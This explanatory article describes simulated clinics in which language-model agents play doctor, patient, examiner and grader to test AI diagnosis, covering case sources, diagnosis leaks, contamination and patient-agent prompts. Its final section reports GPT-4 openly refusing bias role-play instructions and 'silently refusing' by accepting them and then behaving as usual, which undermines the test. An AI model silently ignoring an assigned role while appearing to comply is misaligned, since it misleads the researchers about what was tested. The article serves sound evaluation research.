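# Simulated clinics with doctor, patient and examiner agents for testing how well AI diagnoses

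## What a simulated clinic is and why AI is tested in one

A simulated clinic is a computer program in which language models play the people in a medical consultation, so that researchers can test the model playing the doctor. That model questions a simulated patient, asks for examinations and tests, and names a diagnosis, which the program compares with the one on record for the case. Researchers have built such clinics since early 2024, largely because models were doing very well on written medical exams, but nobody could tell from their scores how they would cope with a patient.

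A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. If the text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer. The text can also include instructions, such as to speak as a 41-year-old woman who does not know what is wrong with her, so one model can play many parts. A language-model agent is a model with a role, some information of its own and the means to act more than once. It reads what has happened so far, produces a message or a request, receives the reply and continues from there. The doctor and the patient in a simulated clinic may well run on the same model, with different instructions and different information.

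### What a written case leaves out

The older way to test a model's medical ability is the written-case test, which gives the model all the information about a patient at once. The best-known example is MedQA, introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). It contains multiple-choice questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, taken from the medical board exams of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Researchers often use only the American part, as in *MedMASLab* (2026).

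*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) includes a sample question about a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure who comes for a routine check. The question gives his three medicines, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure of 145/95, and describes a heart murmur late in the phase when the heart fills. The model has to pick the most likely cause from a list.

That takes medical knowledge, but much of the work is done before the model starts. Somebody asked the man about his medicines, measured his blood pressure, listened to his chest and recognised the murmur. The question writer also chose which facts to include, and a fact in an exam question is usually there for a reason. In a consulting room, a doctor who never listens to the heart never learns that there is a murmur to explain. The doctor also cannot count on the patient to supply what is missing. In *AI Hospital*,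 the first of the main simulated clinics, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out that patients often understand medical concepts only vaguely and cannot describe their condition fully in one go, so they depend on the doctor to lead.

An experiment from before the current generation of models suggests how much a doctor's questions help with diagnosis. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, collected 710 records from a Chinese website where parents described a sick child and a doctor then asked about other symptoms. A statistical classifier chose the right disease out of four in 59% of cases when it saw only the parent's description, and in 71% when it also saw the symptoms that the doctor's questions had revealed. Nearly all of that gain came from three of the diseases, above all bronchitis, while infantile diarrhoea was almost as easy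 to recognise from the first description. A program that had to choose its own questions reached 65%. The test set had only 142 records, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but their order is what one would expect if asking good questions is a separate skill from reasoning over the answers, which is all that a written-case test measures.

This mattered less when models still failed the written tests. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentClinic*, cite a rise in model scores on United States Medical Licensing Examination questions from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023. People need about 60% to pass. They object that such questions provide all the necessary information in advance, whereas clinical work is a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. Models do tend to score lower when they have to find the information themselves. Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026),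 in *MedDialogRubrics*, compare multiple-choice tests to the theory part of a driving test and AgentClinic to the road test, although a simulated clinic is closer to a driving simulator because a road test takes place among real drivers.

### One consultation and the agents in it

A simulated clinic starts with a case file, a structured record from which each agent receives only its own part. In an invented example, the file describes a 41-year-old woman with Graves' disease, in which the immune system causes the thyroid gland to produce too much hormone.

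| Agent | What it receives | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agent (the model under test) | The task: find out what is wrong with a woman of 41 | Her symptoms, her history, the test results, the diagnosis |
| Patient agent | Three months of a racing heart, weight loss despite a larger appetite, shaky hands, a sister with thyroid trouble | The test results, the diagnosis |
| Examiner agent | Pulse of 112, a fast but regular heart tracing, blood tests showing an overactive thyroid, antibodies typical of Graves' disease | Her own account of her illness, the diagnosis |
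| Grader agent | The reference diagnosis: Graves' disease | How the consultation went |

The patient agent complains that her heart keeps racing. The doctor agent asks how long this has gone on (three months) and whether she is under strain at work (a little, like everyone). A doctor agent that stopped here might diagnose anxiety, but this one asks about her weight and learns that she has lost some despite eating more than she used to. It does not ask about her family, so it never learns about her sister. When it requests a heart tracing, the examiner agent reports a fast but regular rhythm. The doctor agent then requests thyroid blood tests, which show an overactive gland, and gives overactive thyroid as its diagnosis.

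The doctor agent never requested the antibody result, which would have identified the cause, so it stays in the examiner agent's part of the file. The grader agent now has to decide whether "overactive thyroid" matches the reference diagnosis, the one listed as correct in the case file. A strict grader would reject it, though a lenient one might not. If the same case had been a written question, one paragraph would have mentioned the weight loss, the sister and the antibodies, and few current models would have missed the answer.

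Most simulated clinics also set a turn limit, the largest number of exchanges allowed before the doctor agent must give a diagnosis. They use separate roles for the model under test, which plays the doctor, and the simulator model, which plays the patient and examiner agents. Researchers change the doctor model but keep the simulator model fixed, so that every model tested meets the same patient, as far as a language model can play one consistently.

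In a simulated clinic, the examiner agent returns the results of examinations and tests when the doctor agent asks for them. Unlike the examiner in a medical student's practical exam, it does not grade anyone. Fan and colleagues use the word in this sense, as does *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). AgentClinic and *MedAgentSim* (Almansoori, Kumar and Cholakkal, 2025) call this agent a "measurement agent". The agent that grades is called the "Chief Physician" in AI Hospital and the "moderator" in AgentClinic. *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "examiner" in the medical-school sense, for a language model that scores another model playing the student.

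### The models from medical training

Medical schools faced much the same problem with their students half a century earlier. According to *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, a history from January 2026, multiple-choice questions were then making written exams more objective, while critics found oral exams unreliable. Most people regarded the clinical exam as the part that mattered, but it dealt largely with physical examination and hardly at all with history taking, the questioning of the patient. In 1974 John Stokes published a critique of the clinical exam and recommended, among other things, that examiners mark from a checklist.

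Medical schools already test students on people trained to act as patients. According to *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*, Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, introduced these "programmed patients" in 1963 because his students wanted to practise on somebody before they had to practise on sick people. They are now usually called standardized patients. A standardized patient is a person, often an actor, who has learned to present a particular patient's symptoms, history and behaviour in the same way every time. *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients*, a position paper from a German committee, reserves "standardized" for exams and prefers "simulated patient" in teaching, where small variations do less harm. Exams need consistency because if two students met different patients, nobody could tell whether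 a difference in their marks came from the students.

The objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, builds an exam around this idea. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* describes the usual form, in which all candidates rotate through about ten stations of five to ten minutes each. Everyone does the same task at a given station, and examiners often mark it with a standard checklist. The checklist makes marking more consistent, but a known weakness is that a candidate can collect many small marks, miss something essential and still pass the station. Simulated clinics that grade by checklist have the same weakness. If they grade only the final diagnosis, a lucky guess after careless questioning earns full credit.

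Yao and colleagues place multiple-choice questions and the OSCE on Miller's pyramid, a scheme from medical education that ranks what an assessment can show. Multiple-choice questions test the bottom two levels, whether a student "knows" and "knows how". The OSCE tests the third, "shows how". The level above is what a doctor does at work with real patients, which no staged exam can test. The researchers based their own test on Step 2 Clinical Skills, a practical exam that used to be part of American medical licensing. The candidate read a few facts on the door, asked the patient about 30 to 40 questions, carried out three to five physical examinations, explained the findings and wrote a note with up to three possible diagnoses and the evidence for each.

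The patient agent is a software version of a standardized patient, and its case file serves as the actor's script. Schmidgall and colleagues call the format of their case files an OSCE template. A student at an OSCE station has to place the stethoscope and interpret the sound, but a doctor agent types a request and the examiner agent returns the finding in words. This difference matters when interpreting the results, because the model gets credit for thinking of the examination without having to perform it.

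But software makes it easy to run many consultations. The Step 2 Clinical Skills exam used 12 cases to decide whether a student passed, while Tang and colleagues generated five sets of 300 cases to compare 15 models.

### From symptom-asking programs to simulated clinics

The direct predecessors of these systems were programs that learned to ask about symptoms by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. In Liu and colleagues' 2018 version, the program gained 44 points for a correct diagnosis, lost 22 for a failure and lost one for every turn, to discourage needless questions. It practised on a simulated patient that followed fixed rules. For each case, the simulated patient held a disease, the symptoms in the parent's first description and the further symptoms that had emerged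 in conversation. It could answer a question about a symptom with true, false or not sure. The consultation failed if the program named the wrong disease or used up its 22 turns.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Knowledge-Routed Relational Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, found that such programs asked repetitive and often irrelevant questions. They added a map of which symptoms go with which diseases, so that the program would ask about symptoms that could distinguish between the likely diseases. In their example, a parent reports that a baby vomited in the night. The improved program asks about fever, appetite and bloating, then diagnoses indigestion.

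Before large language models arrived, researchers were thus already using simulated patients with hidden information, a limit on turns and a check against a recorded answer. But the programs chose only among four or five childhood diseases and a fixed list of symptoms, and they could not order a blood test. Researchers also used the simulated patient mainly to train the programs. Once general language models could hold a medical conversation without such training, researchers could use a simulated patient mainly to test them.

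AI Hospital made that change. Fan and colleagues released it in February 2024 and published it at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025. Zhongyu Wei of Fudan University worked on both AI Hospital and the 2018 program. The team took Chinese medical records and divided each one between a patient agent, which speaks in everyday language, and an examiner agent, which holds the test reports. A grader agent compares the doctor agent's closing report with the full record and scores it in five parts: symptoms, examinations, diagnosis, the reasons for the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The separate scores reveal when a doctor agent guesses well but examines poorly.

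Schmidgall and colleagues posted the first version of AgentClinic in May 2024, and *npj Digital Medicine* published it in April 2026. They turned written exam questions, including MedQA's, into consultations so that a model's scores in the two formats could be compared. They also added medical images to some cases, let the doctor agent search the web or keep a notebook from one patient to the next, and ran the conversations in seven languages. The researchers can also instruct the patient or doctor agent to act out a bias, such as distrust of the doctor, and afterwards ask the patient agent whether it would come back.

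MedAgentSim followed in March 2025 and appeared later that year at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing. Its agents walk around a hospital that looks like a simple video game, and a person can take over the doctor or the patient. The larger change was that Almansoori and colleagues wanted to improve the doctor agent as well as test it, so their system stores solved cases and lessons from corrected mistakes, and retrieves the relevant ones when a similar patient arrives. In this respect, it is closer to the training programs of 2018 than AI Hospital was.

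Any fixed collection of cases may have appeared, with its answers, in a model's training text. To avoid this, ClinDEF (December 2025) generates new patients from a database of diseases and symptoms and a medical encyclopedia, though Tang and colleagues acknowledge that real cases remain the gold standard. They draw on the OSCE for scoring as well as format. Besides checking the diagnosis, they count the turns the doctor agent needs and the useful findings it elicits. A language model also marks the whole conversation on seven criteria, including the completeness of the history and the justification for each test.

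Other research groups have since adopted the approach. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (February 2026) ran AgentClinic with newer models in its four roles. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (September 2026) used only two agents, a physician and a patient, and restricted the patient to the facts of its case.

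## Choosing the cases and dividing them among the agents

A simulated clinic needs patients with known diagnoses. Builders base them on hospital records, exam questions or published puzzles, or have a language model write new cases. The source can greatly affect the score. In AgentClinic, Schmidgall and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, correctly diagnosed 62% of the patients based on exam questions, 43% of those based on hospital records and 37% of those based on published puzzles.

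### Where the cases come from

AI Hospital uses hospital records that Fan and colleagues collected from a public Chinese website. They had physicians review the records and dropped the incomplete ones, which left 506. Surgery supplied 180 and internal medicine 153, followed by obstetrics and gynaecology (94), paediatrics (29), ear, nose and throat (23) and other departments (27). Surgery and internal medicine therefore account for two thirds of any average over the collection, and paediatrics for very little. Records are useful because they come from real patients, with whatever other conditions those patients had. But busy doctors wrote them for other purposes, so they may have gaps or errors.

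Schmidgall and colleagues drew on MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified American hospital records. About 34,000 of its 40,000 patients have several diagnoses, and some have hundreds. A doctor agent in AgentClinic has to name a single disease, so the researchers kept only the 6,000 or so patients with one diagnosis and used the first 200. This makes marking simple, but it excludes nearly everyone with more than one illness. The remaining cases are detailed. When the doctor agent requests a blood count, for example, it gets thirteen values and has to work out whether any of them matters.

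Exam questions make tidy cases, and a model's score on the original written questions can be compared with its score in the simulated clinic. AgentClinic has 215 patients based on MedQA questions and, for testing by specialty, another 260 based on MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions. But the questions and their answers have been on the internet for years, so models may have been trained on them.

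The published puzzles come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which prints difficult cases as challenges for its readers. Schmidgall and colleagues sampled 120 out of 932, each with a medical image and a diagnosis that pathologists had confirmed. Their answers are the most trustworthy of the three sources. But the puzzles are seldom common cases, so an AI that scores low on them may still be competent at everyday medicine. Almansoori and colleagues use the same three sources in MedAgentSim, with 288 patients from MIMIC-IV, sets of 106 and 214 cases from MedQA, and sets of 15 and 120 from the journal.

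ClinDEF writes its own patients. Tang and colleagues describe the process as a mapping:

G : (K_G, K_E, Θ) → C

The program picks a disease from a knowledge graph, a database that records which symptoms go with which diseases, and looks up the disease's description in a medical encyclopedia. A language model then invents a patient and a set of symptoms, within limits set by the graph. The finished case profile contains the disease, its description, the patient's details and the symptoms.

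The language model is instructed to write six sections: basic information, past history, the complaint and how it developed, a structured list of symptoms, physical findings, and test results. It must not mention a diagnosis or treatment. One sample profile describes a 35-year-old woman with fatigue, weight gain, headaches and no periods, who bled severely after giving birth and then produced no milk.

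MedAgentSim also has a mode in which the patient agent makes up its own illness, symptoms and test results. This takes even less work, but without a graph or an encyclopedia, the diagnosis has no basis other than the output of the model that generated it.

### From record to case file

Fan and colleagues sort each record into three kinds of information. The patient agent gets the subjective information, which is what the patient could tell a doctor, such as symptoms, past illnesses and habits. The examiner agent gets the objective information, which consists of test reports. Only the grader agent sees the third kind, diagnosis and treatment, which covers what the doctor decided, why, and what happened next. GPT-4 writes the patient agent's opening complaint from the record.

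The appendix to AI Hospital contains a complete record, number 1569, from a gynaecology department. The table follows it from top to bottom.

| Part of the record | Main contents | Agent that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details and complaint | Woman of 28, office worker. No periods for six months, since an abortion and a second procedure to empty the womb. Recurring abdominal pain for four months | Patient |
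| Present illness | Bleeding ten days after the abortion, which led to the second procedure. Pain that lasts three to five days, stops by itself and returns about 20 days later. No fever, vomiting or diarrhoea | Patient |
| Past history | Regular but painful periods before this, one birth | Patient |
| Tests | Ultrasound with an echo-free area of 2.6 by 0.9 cm inside the womb, which suggests fluid. Normal blood count, unremarkable sex hormones, negative pregnancy test | Examiner |
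| Physical examination | Tender lower abdomen, tender womb, reddened cervix | Examiner |
| Diagnosis | Periods absent because of scar tissue in the cervix and womb; a polyp in the lining of the womb | Grader only |
| Reasons for the diagnosis | Two procedures, recurring pain, no periods, pain on moving the cervix, tender womb, fluid on ultrasound | Grader only |
| Treatment | A camera passed into the womb reveals scar tissue and a finger-shaped growth. Surgeons remove both, and the laboratory identifies a polyp. A period arrives a month later | Grader only |

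One row involves a judgement, because Fan and colleagues define objective information by its test reports and do not say where the physical examination belongs. It fits most naturally with the examiner agent, since a patient cannot report the colour of her own cervix, and the AgentClinic template explicitly puts physical findings there.

A capable doctor agent can solve most of this case. It asks the patient about her periods, learns of the two procedures, notices that the pain returns every month, and requests an ultrasound. Fluid in the womb of a woman who has monthly pain but no bleeding suggests that scar tissue is trapping the blood.

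Only the camera and the laboratory revealed the polyp, however, and both findings are in the treatment section, which neither the patient agent nor the examiner agent can see. If the doctor agent sensibly asks for the camera examination, the examiner agent replies that there is no abnormality, because it has no such result on file. The grader agent still compares the doctor agent's answer with both diagnoses, so full marks require a finding that the consultation cannot supply.

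The record also has smaller flaws. The doctor's reasons include pain on moving the cervix, which is missing from the physical examination. The womb tilts backwards in the ultrasound but forwards in the physical examination. Fan and colleagues print this record to illustrate their quality check, in which physicians judged whether the diagnosis, the reasons and the treatment were right. The physicians did not have to judge whether anyone could reach the diagnosis from the parts that the patient and examiner agents hold. A builder should check this for every case by giving a physician only those two parts.

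AgentClinic and MedAgentSim add a step to turn exam questions, which are written as paragraphs, into structured cases. Schmidgall and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort each case into a template with separate fields for the doctor's task, the patient's history and symptoms, the physical findings, the test results and the correct diagnosis. Almansoori and colleagues used GPT-4o in the same way. Both teams checked the output by hand, which is necessary because a model may well fill an empty field, such as blood pressure, with a plausible number.

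### What the first doctor was looking for

Dividing the record determines which agent holds each fact, but it cannot add facts that nobody wrote down. Fan and colleagues note that if a test result appears in a record, a doctor recommended that test. Most of the history likewise consists of answers to questions that a doctor thought worth asking.

A reader can almost reconstruct the doctor's reasoning from record 1569. The opening complaint already connects the missing periods to the two procedures, whereas a patient might have said only that her stomach hurt. The doctor recorded that the pain had not moved and that there was no tenderness over the appendix, presumably to rule out appendicitis. The pregnancy test and the hormone tests checked for two other common reasons for periods to stop. But the record has nothing about headaches, weight changes or the thyroid. A doctor agent trying to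 rule out a pituitary or thyroid disorder would have good reason to ask about these, and the case file would have no answer.

A doctor agent that reasons like the original doctor will therefore find most of the information it asks for in the file, while one that takes a different but equally sensible route will often find it missing. The score partly measures how closely the agent resembles the original doctor. This effect is stronger with exam questions, because the writer knew the answer before choosing any symptoms. ClinDEF also starts with a disease and then creates the patient.

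Because the original doctor's suspicion determined which tests were ordered, the record can also hide that doctor's mistakes. A doctor who settled too early on the wrong disease will not have ordered the test that would have exposed the error, so the record will look consistent.

### Wrong reference diagnoses

Fan and colleagues hired doctors from the relevant departments to check 50 of their records, five from each of ten departments. A record passed if its diagnosis, reasons and treatment were all "fundamentally correct", and 47 of the 50 (94%) passed.

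Fifty records is a small sample, and 47 passes are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 84% to 98%, by a standard calculation (the Wilson interval). The best estimate is that about 30 of all 506 records are faulty, but the number could be as low as 10 or as high as 82. These ranges assume a simple random draw, but the sample took five records from each department, which gives small departments more weight than they have in the collection. To estimate the rate to within two percentage points either way, physicians would have to read about half of the records.

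Suppose that a share e of the reference diagnoses is wrong and that the doctor agent's correct answers to those cases count as errors. An agent that is right in a share a of cases then scores a × (1 − e). With e at 6%, a perfect doctor agent scores 94%, or between 84% and 98% across the range of uncertainty in e. An agent that is right 80% of the time scores about 75%. The maximum score for diagnosis alone may be somewhat higher, because some of the three failed records may have had a correct diagnosis and a poor treatment. A doctor agent can also gain credit wrongly, by making the same mistake as the original doctor.

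None of this explains the low scores in AI Hospital, where GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100 for diagnosis in consultation and 59 when it received the patient's and examiner's information all at once. Wrong labels matter more as models approach a perfect score. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on medical exam questions, and the best reached 94.7% on the multiple-choice form of MedQA. When scores are that high, a few wrong answers in the key can decide which model ranks first.

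The same researchers found suspect answer keys with a simple method. From the questions that all twelve of their main models had missed, they flagged those on which at least eight models gave the same answer, then inspected them for patterns. A physician can check the flagged questions first, but agreement among models does not prove the key wrong, since models learn from much the same texts and can make the same mistake. In a simulated clinic, the models should see the whole case file for this check; otherwise they may agree on a wrong answer only because they all failed to ask the same question.

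ClinDEF's program picks the disease first, so a case cannot have a wrong label in the ordinary sense, but the patient may not fit the disease. Five reviewers with clinical training read 200 cases and, by majority vote, found the patient's and examiner's statements realistic and medically consistent in 93.5%. The other 13 cases limit the highest achievable score, much as wrong labels do. The same calculation puts the share of sound cases between 89% and 96%.

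### Leaks of the diagnosis

A leak makes a case too easy. AgentClinic's sample case is a 45-year-old man who develops chest pain and shortness of breath while walking his dog. The reference diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The examiner agent holds the result of a CT scan of the lung arteries, which reads "Acute segmental pulmonary embolism in the right lower lobe", so a doctor agent that requests the scan only has to repeat the phrase to get the diagnosis right.

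Whether this is a fault depends on what the builder wants to test. Radiologists write such reports, and real doctors rely on them. The case still tests whether the doctor agent thinks of a clot and orders the right scan, but not whether it can interpret a finding. If interpretation matters, the builder can describe what the scan looks like and leave out the conclusion, or supply the image.

The information given to the patient agent can also reveal the diagnosis, most often through the past history. The woman in ClinDEF's sample profile has already been diagnosed with a pituitary adenoma, a benign tumour of the pituitary gland. If that is the reference diagnosis, the doctor agent can solve the case with one question about earlier illnesses. But her severe bleeding in childbirth and lack of breast milk fit Sheehan's syndrome, in which blood loss damages the gland. The adenoma would then be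 misleading. The profile does not name the reference diagnosis, so only someone who already knows it can tell whether the adenoma gives away the answer.

ClinDEF's patient and examiner agents could also reveal the diagnosis, because both receive a description of the disease, with instructions not to give the diagnosis away. AI Hospital and AgentClinic avoid this risk by withholding the diagnosis from both agents. The reviewers found that a ClinDEF agent had disclosed the diagnosis in only 2 of the 200 cases, a rate that would produce about three disclosures in each set of 300. However, the reviewers were looking for outright disclosure, and a patient agent that has the disease's encyclopedia entry may also describe its illness in textbook terms without naming it.

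A builder can easily find some leaks by searching the patient's and examiner's parts for the diagnosis, its synonyms and its abbreviations, or by giving a model only the patient's part and seeing how often it names the disease. Cases that even the weakest doctor agents solve within two or three turns are also worth checking.

### Cases the model has already seen

A doctor agent may also know the answer because the case was in its training text. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to rule out because companies seldom publish what they train on. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 may have learned from MedQA. AI Hospital's records come from a public website, so models may have trained on them too. Hospital records that have never been online are safer, provided the model being tested was not trained on them. In *Memorization in Large Language Models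 in Medicine* (2025), models trained further on exam questions could regenerate 14% to 21% of the answer options after these were removed. Models trained on clinical records became better at diagnosis but also reproduced passages from the records, including 3,192 pieces of protected health information. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records should therefore test it on patients whose records it left out of the training.

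Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the missing question. The strongest models succeeded for one question in four, which suggests that they had seen many of the questions before, although distinctive choices can also give a question away. Yet their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so familiarity does not seem to account for most of their score.

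Schmidgall and colleagues offer a different reassurance about memorisation. They found that a model's score on MedQA was only weakly related to its score on the same material in AgentClinic. This is poor evidence either way, because the consultation also removes the answer choices. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment, that change alone cut average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%, so a model could have memorised the exam and still do badly in the new format. It could also recognise a case partway through a consultation, when the patient mentions a distinctive detail.

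A more direct check for memorisation is to write new questions. For *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which presents a model trained for medical reasoning, physicians wrote 100 questions about recent guidelines. The model scored 73.0% on them, against an average of 75.1% on the public tests, and the paper concludes that memorisation had not inflated its results. But with 100 questions, the margin of error is about nine points in each direction, so the results could still be inflated by a fair amount.

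Software can produce new cases in much larger numbers. In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared eleven models on three fixed collections of diagnostic cases and on new versions of those cases. Their program, DyReMe, looks up a disease that resembles the correct one and uses it to add misleading details, such as the patient suggesting the wrong diagnosis or mentioning an irrelevant past illness. It then rewrites the case in the style of a particular kind of patient, and a second step checks and repairs it. The researchers also ran two older programs that mainly reword cases or add noise to them.

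GPT-5 scored 73.8 on the fixed cases and 67.7 on DyReMe's. The other ten models fell too, by between 8% and 15% of their original scores. These drops show that the models are easy to mislead, but not how much of their original scores came from memory, because Zhang and colleagues had added misleading information, which makes a case harder whether or not a model has seen it before. If the models had been reciting familiar wording, new wording alone should have lowered their scores. Yet on the cases from Self-Evolving, an older program, GPT-5 scored 74.3, and most of the other models also did slightly better than on the originals. DyVal2, another older program, which paraphrases, adds noise and changes the order, brought GPT-5 down to 70.7, a smaller drop than DyReMe's. These results do not rule out contamination, since a model that remembers the substance of a case might recognize it in a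 new wording.

Three doctoral students in clinical medicine rated DyReMe's questions at 3.89 out of 5 for rationality and clinical relevance, compared with 3.97 for a separate sample of original questions. This is reassuring about single questions, but DyReMe produces only those, so the ratings don't show whether a simulated patient would stay consistent across many answers and test results.

ClinDEF does try to generate whole patients, and no model can have seen them before the test. But a model can have seen the encyclopedia they are based on, since language models train on medical reference works. A model that has learned the typical picture of each disease will find it again in ClinDEF's patients, because Tang and colleagues instruct the generator to choose an age and sex that suit the disease and to keep the test results in line with its typical manifestations. It will rarely produce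 an old man whose heart attack causes no chest pain, or a woman whose two illnesses mask each other. Tang and colleagues count the absence of missing and ambiguous information as an advantage, because it makes a wrong diagnosis more clearly the doctor agent's fault.

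## Making the patient agent answer like a patient

The case file fixes what the patient agent can know, but the agent's instructions largely determine how much of that it tells the doctor agent. A patient agent that recited everything in reply to the first question would turn the consultation back into a written case, while sufficiently vague answers would make every case unsolvable. Builders try to get a level of detail between these extremes, mostly by adjusting the prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation starts.

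### AI Hospital's instructions to the patient

In AI Hospital, the patient agent's prompt contains a personality, the patient's part of the record and eight rules.

| Rule | What the patient agent must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep to its personality and its record |
| 2 | Start each message by marking it as meant for the doctor or for the examiner |
| 3 | Begin with the main complaint |
| 4 | Answer questions about the present illness, past illnesses and personal history from the record |
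| 5 | Ask the examiner for the results as soon as the doctor requests or suggests a test |
| 6 | Speak colloquially and as briefly as possible, giving only the most important information |
| 7 | Repeat the examiner's results to the doctor |
| 8 | Add an end marker once the doctor has given a diagnosis, the reasons for it and a treatment plan |

The rules about addressing, tests and endings keep the program running and have little to do with acting like a patient. They also cause some odd behaviour, such as a patient who supposedly knows little about medicine repeating her hormone levels to the doctor. Every patient immediately agrees to every test, and none refuses a camera examination out of fear or a scan because of its cost.

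No rule stops the patient agent from volunteering facts. The closest one asks for short answers with only the most important information, but deciding what is important takes medical judgement. The woman in record 1569 might not think to mention her second procedure, whereas a model trained on a lot of medical text can recognise that it matters. AgentClinic has a more direct rule that the patient agent may describe its symptoms only if the doctor asks, and in one to three sentences.

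AI Hospital's prompt also lacks a rule for questions that the record cannot answer, such as whether this woman has headaches. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) have their patient agent reply that it is unsure or does not know. That answer is safe but strange, since a patient would surely know whether her head hurts. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) instruct the model to make up a relevant response when their source has no information. This sounds more natural, but an invented "no" could rule out the correct disease.

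Fan and colleagues describe four behaviours that they want from the patient agent:

- Cooperation: it answers truthfully and takes the tests, but may not volunteer everything relevant.
- Communication: it uses everyday language, and may leave out important details or describe its illness in a slanted way.
- Curiosity: it voices worries and asks the doctor to explain.
- Personalisation: it has a background, emotions and a character, which GPT-4 invents for each record.

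The rules cover only part of this. They don't include worries, questions to the doctor or a slanted account, so these will appear only if the invented personality happens to encourage them.

### Truthful answers and realistic ones

Fan and colleagues tested the patient agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, on 50 randomly chosen records. Four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen-Max and Wenxin-4.0) each played the doctor in 50 conversations, producing 1,696 question-answer pairs in total. Medical students judged whether each answer was relevant to the question and whether it agreed with the record. If the first two disagreed, a third decided.

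The students found every answer relevant. The share that agreed with the record, which Fan and colleagues call honesty, ranged from 98.1% with Wenxin-4.0 as the doctor to 99.7% with GPT-4. About 16 answers in 200 conversations were false, so up to about 8% of the conversations contained a false answer. Honesty was harder to judge than these high scores suggest. The students' agreement rate on it was 95.6%, so they disagreed about more answers than they finally rejected.

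These results show that the patient agent seldom contradicts its record. They do not show that it behaves like a patient, because a program that answered each question by reading out the relevant line of the record would score 100% on both measures. The students judged only what the agent said, so omissions went unassessed, and nobody measured whether the agent was curious or slanted its descriptions as intended.

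Realism can conflict with this kind of honesty, because real patients get their own histories wrong. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which older adults reported only 17.4% of the strokes visible on brain imaging, though a small stroke can pass unnoticed. A patient agent that reported so few of its strokes would fail AI Hospital's check.

In AgentClinic, three clinicians read 20 conversations and rated each participant's realism from 1 to 10, where 5 meant semi-realistic and 10 very realistic. The patient agent averaged 6.7, slightly above the doctor agent's 6.2. The clinicians complained that the patient agent talked too much and needlessly repeated the doctor's question. When asked about muscle twitching or cramps, for instance, it would answer that it had not experienced any muscle twitching or cramps, where most people would just say no. The three-sentence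 limit did not prevent this because the sentences could still be long.

The 6.7 rating is hard to interpret because the clinicians did not, for comparison, rate any real consultations, which might not have scored 10 either. The clinicians also knew that a language model was playing both parts, which may have lowered their ratings.

### Patients and doctors with a bias

Schmidgall and colleagues also tried to make the consultations more lifelike by giving the agents biases. They count 24 biases in one place and 23 in another, and print 23 prompts, 11 for the patient and 12 for the doctor. Each prompt is a short passage added to the agent's instructions. The biases fall into two groups.

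Cognitive biases are errors in weighing evidence. A patient agent with self-diagnosis bias has researched its symptoms online and remains convinced that it has cancer, whatever the doctor says. A patient agent with recency bias has a friend with similar symptoms who turned out to have cancer. A doctor agent with confirmation bias starts confident that the patient has cancer. All the cognitive biases involve cancer, so they should do the most harm in cases where the doctor agent might plausibly consider cancer.

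Implicit biases are unconscious attitudes towards social groups, but the prompts make the patient agent conscious of them. In the gender prompt, the patient is uncomfortable because the doctor is "a particular gender" and does not trust the doctor's judgement. The prompts for race, religion and culture follow the same pattern. They never name the gender or the race, so the model has little to act on.

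The researchers tested GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, a smaller open model, and averaged the accuracy over each group of biases.

| Condition | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 52% | 37% |
| Patient with a cognitive bias | 48% | 35% |
| Doctor with a cognitive bias | 50.3% | 29% |
| Patient with an implicit bias | 51.3% | 32.7% (patient and doctor together) |
| Doctor with an implicit bias | 50.5% | (included above) |

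GPT-4's losses are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. With 215 test cases, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 without any bias runs from 44% to 58%. Mixtral's eight-point drop with a biased doctor is harder to attribute to chance. The transcripts also support an effect of bias, since the doctor agent sometimes fixated on a recent diagnosis and ignored symptoms the patient mentioned later.

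GPT-4's small accuracy losses don't show that it resists bias better than Mixtral, because an instruction to be biased can affect the diagnosis only if the agent carries it out, and GPT-4 often did not. With gender bias, it openly refused in 25 of the 215 conversations. If a bias is active in a share s of the conversations and lowers accuracy by d points in those, the average loss is s × d. Open refusals alone reduce s only to 0.88, which could not hide a large effect. Silent refusal, where the agent accepts the instruction and then behaves as usual, is a greater problem. Schmidgall and colleagues report that the conversations with implicit bias contained no observable bias. In that case s may be close to zero, and we can learn almost nothing about d from GPT-4's small losses.

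Refusal also has a different effect in each role. A hospital would want a doctor agent to refuse to treat a patient worse because of her race, but if a patient agent refuses to distrust its doctor, the doctor agent never meets the difficult patient the test was meant to provide. The researchers suggest that Mixtral may be the better model for studying bias because its accuracy fell further. However, Mixtral also objected to some instructions, for example by adding a note that it did not judge people by race, so its larger drop in accuracy does not prove that it played the part.

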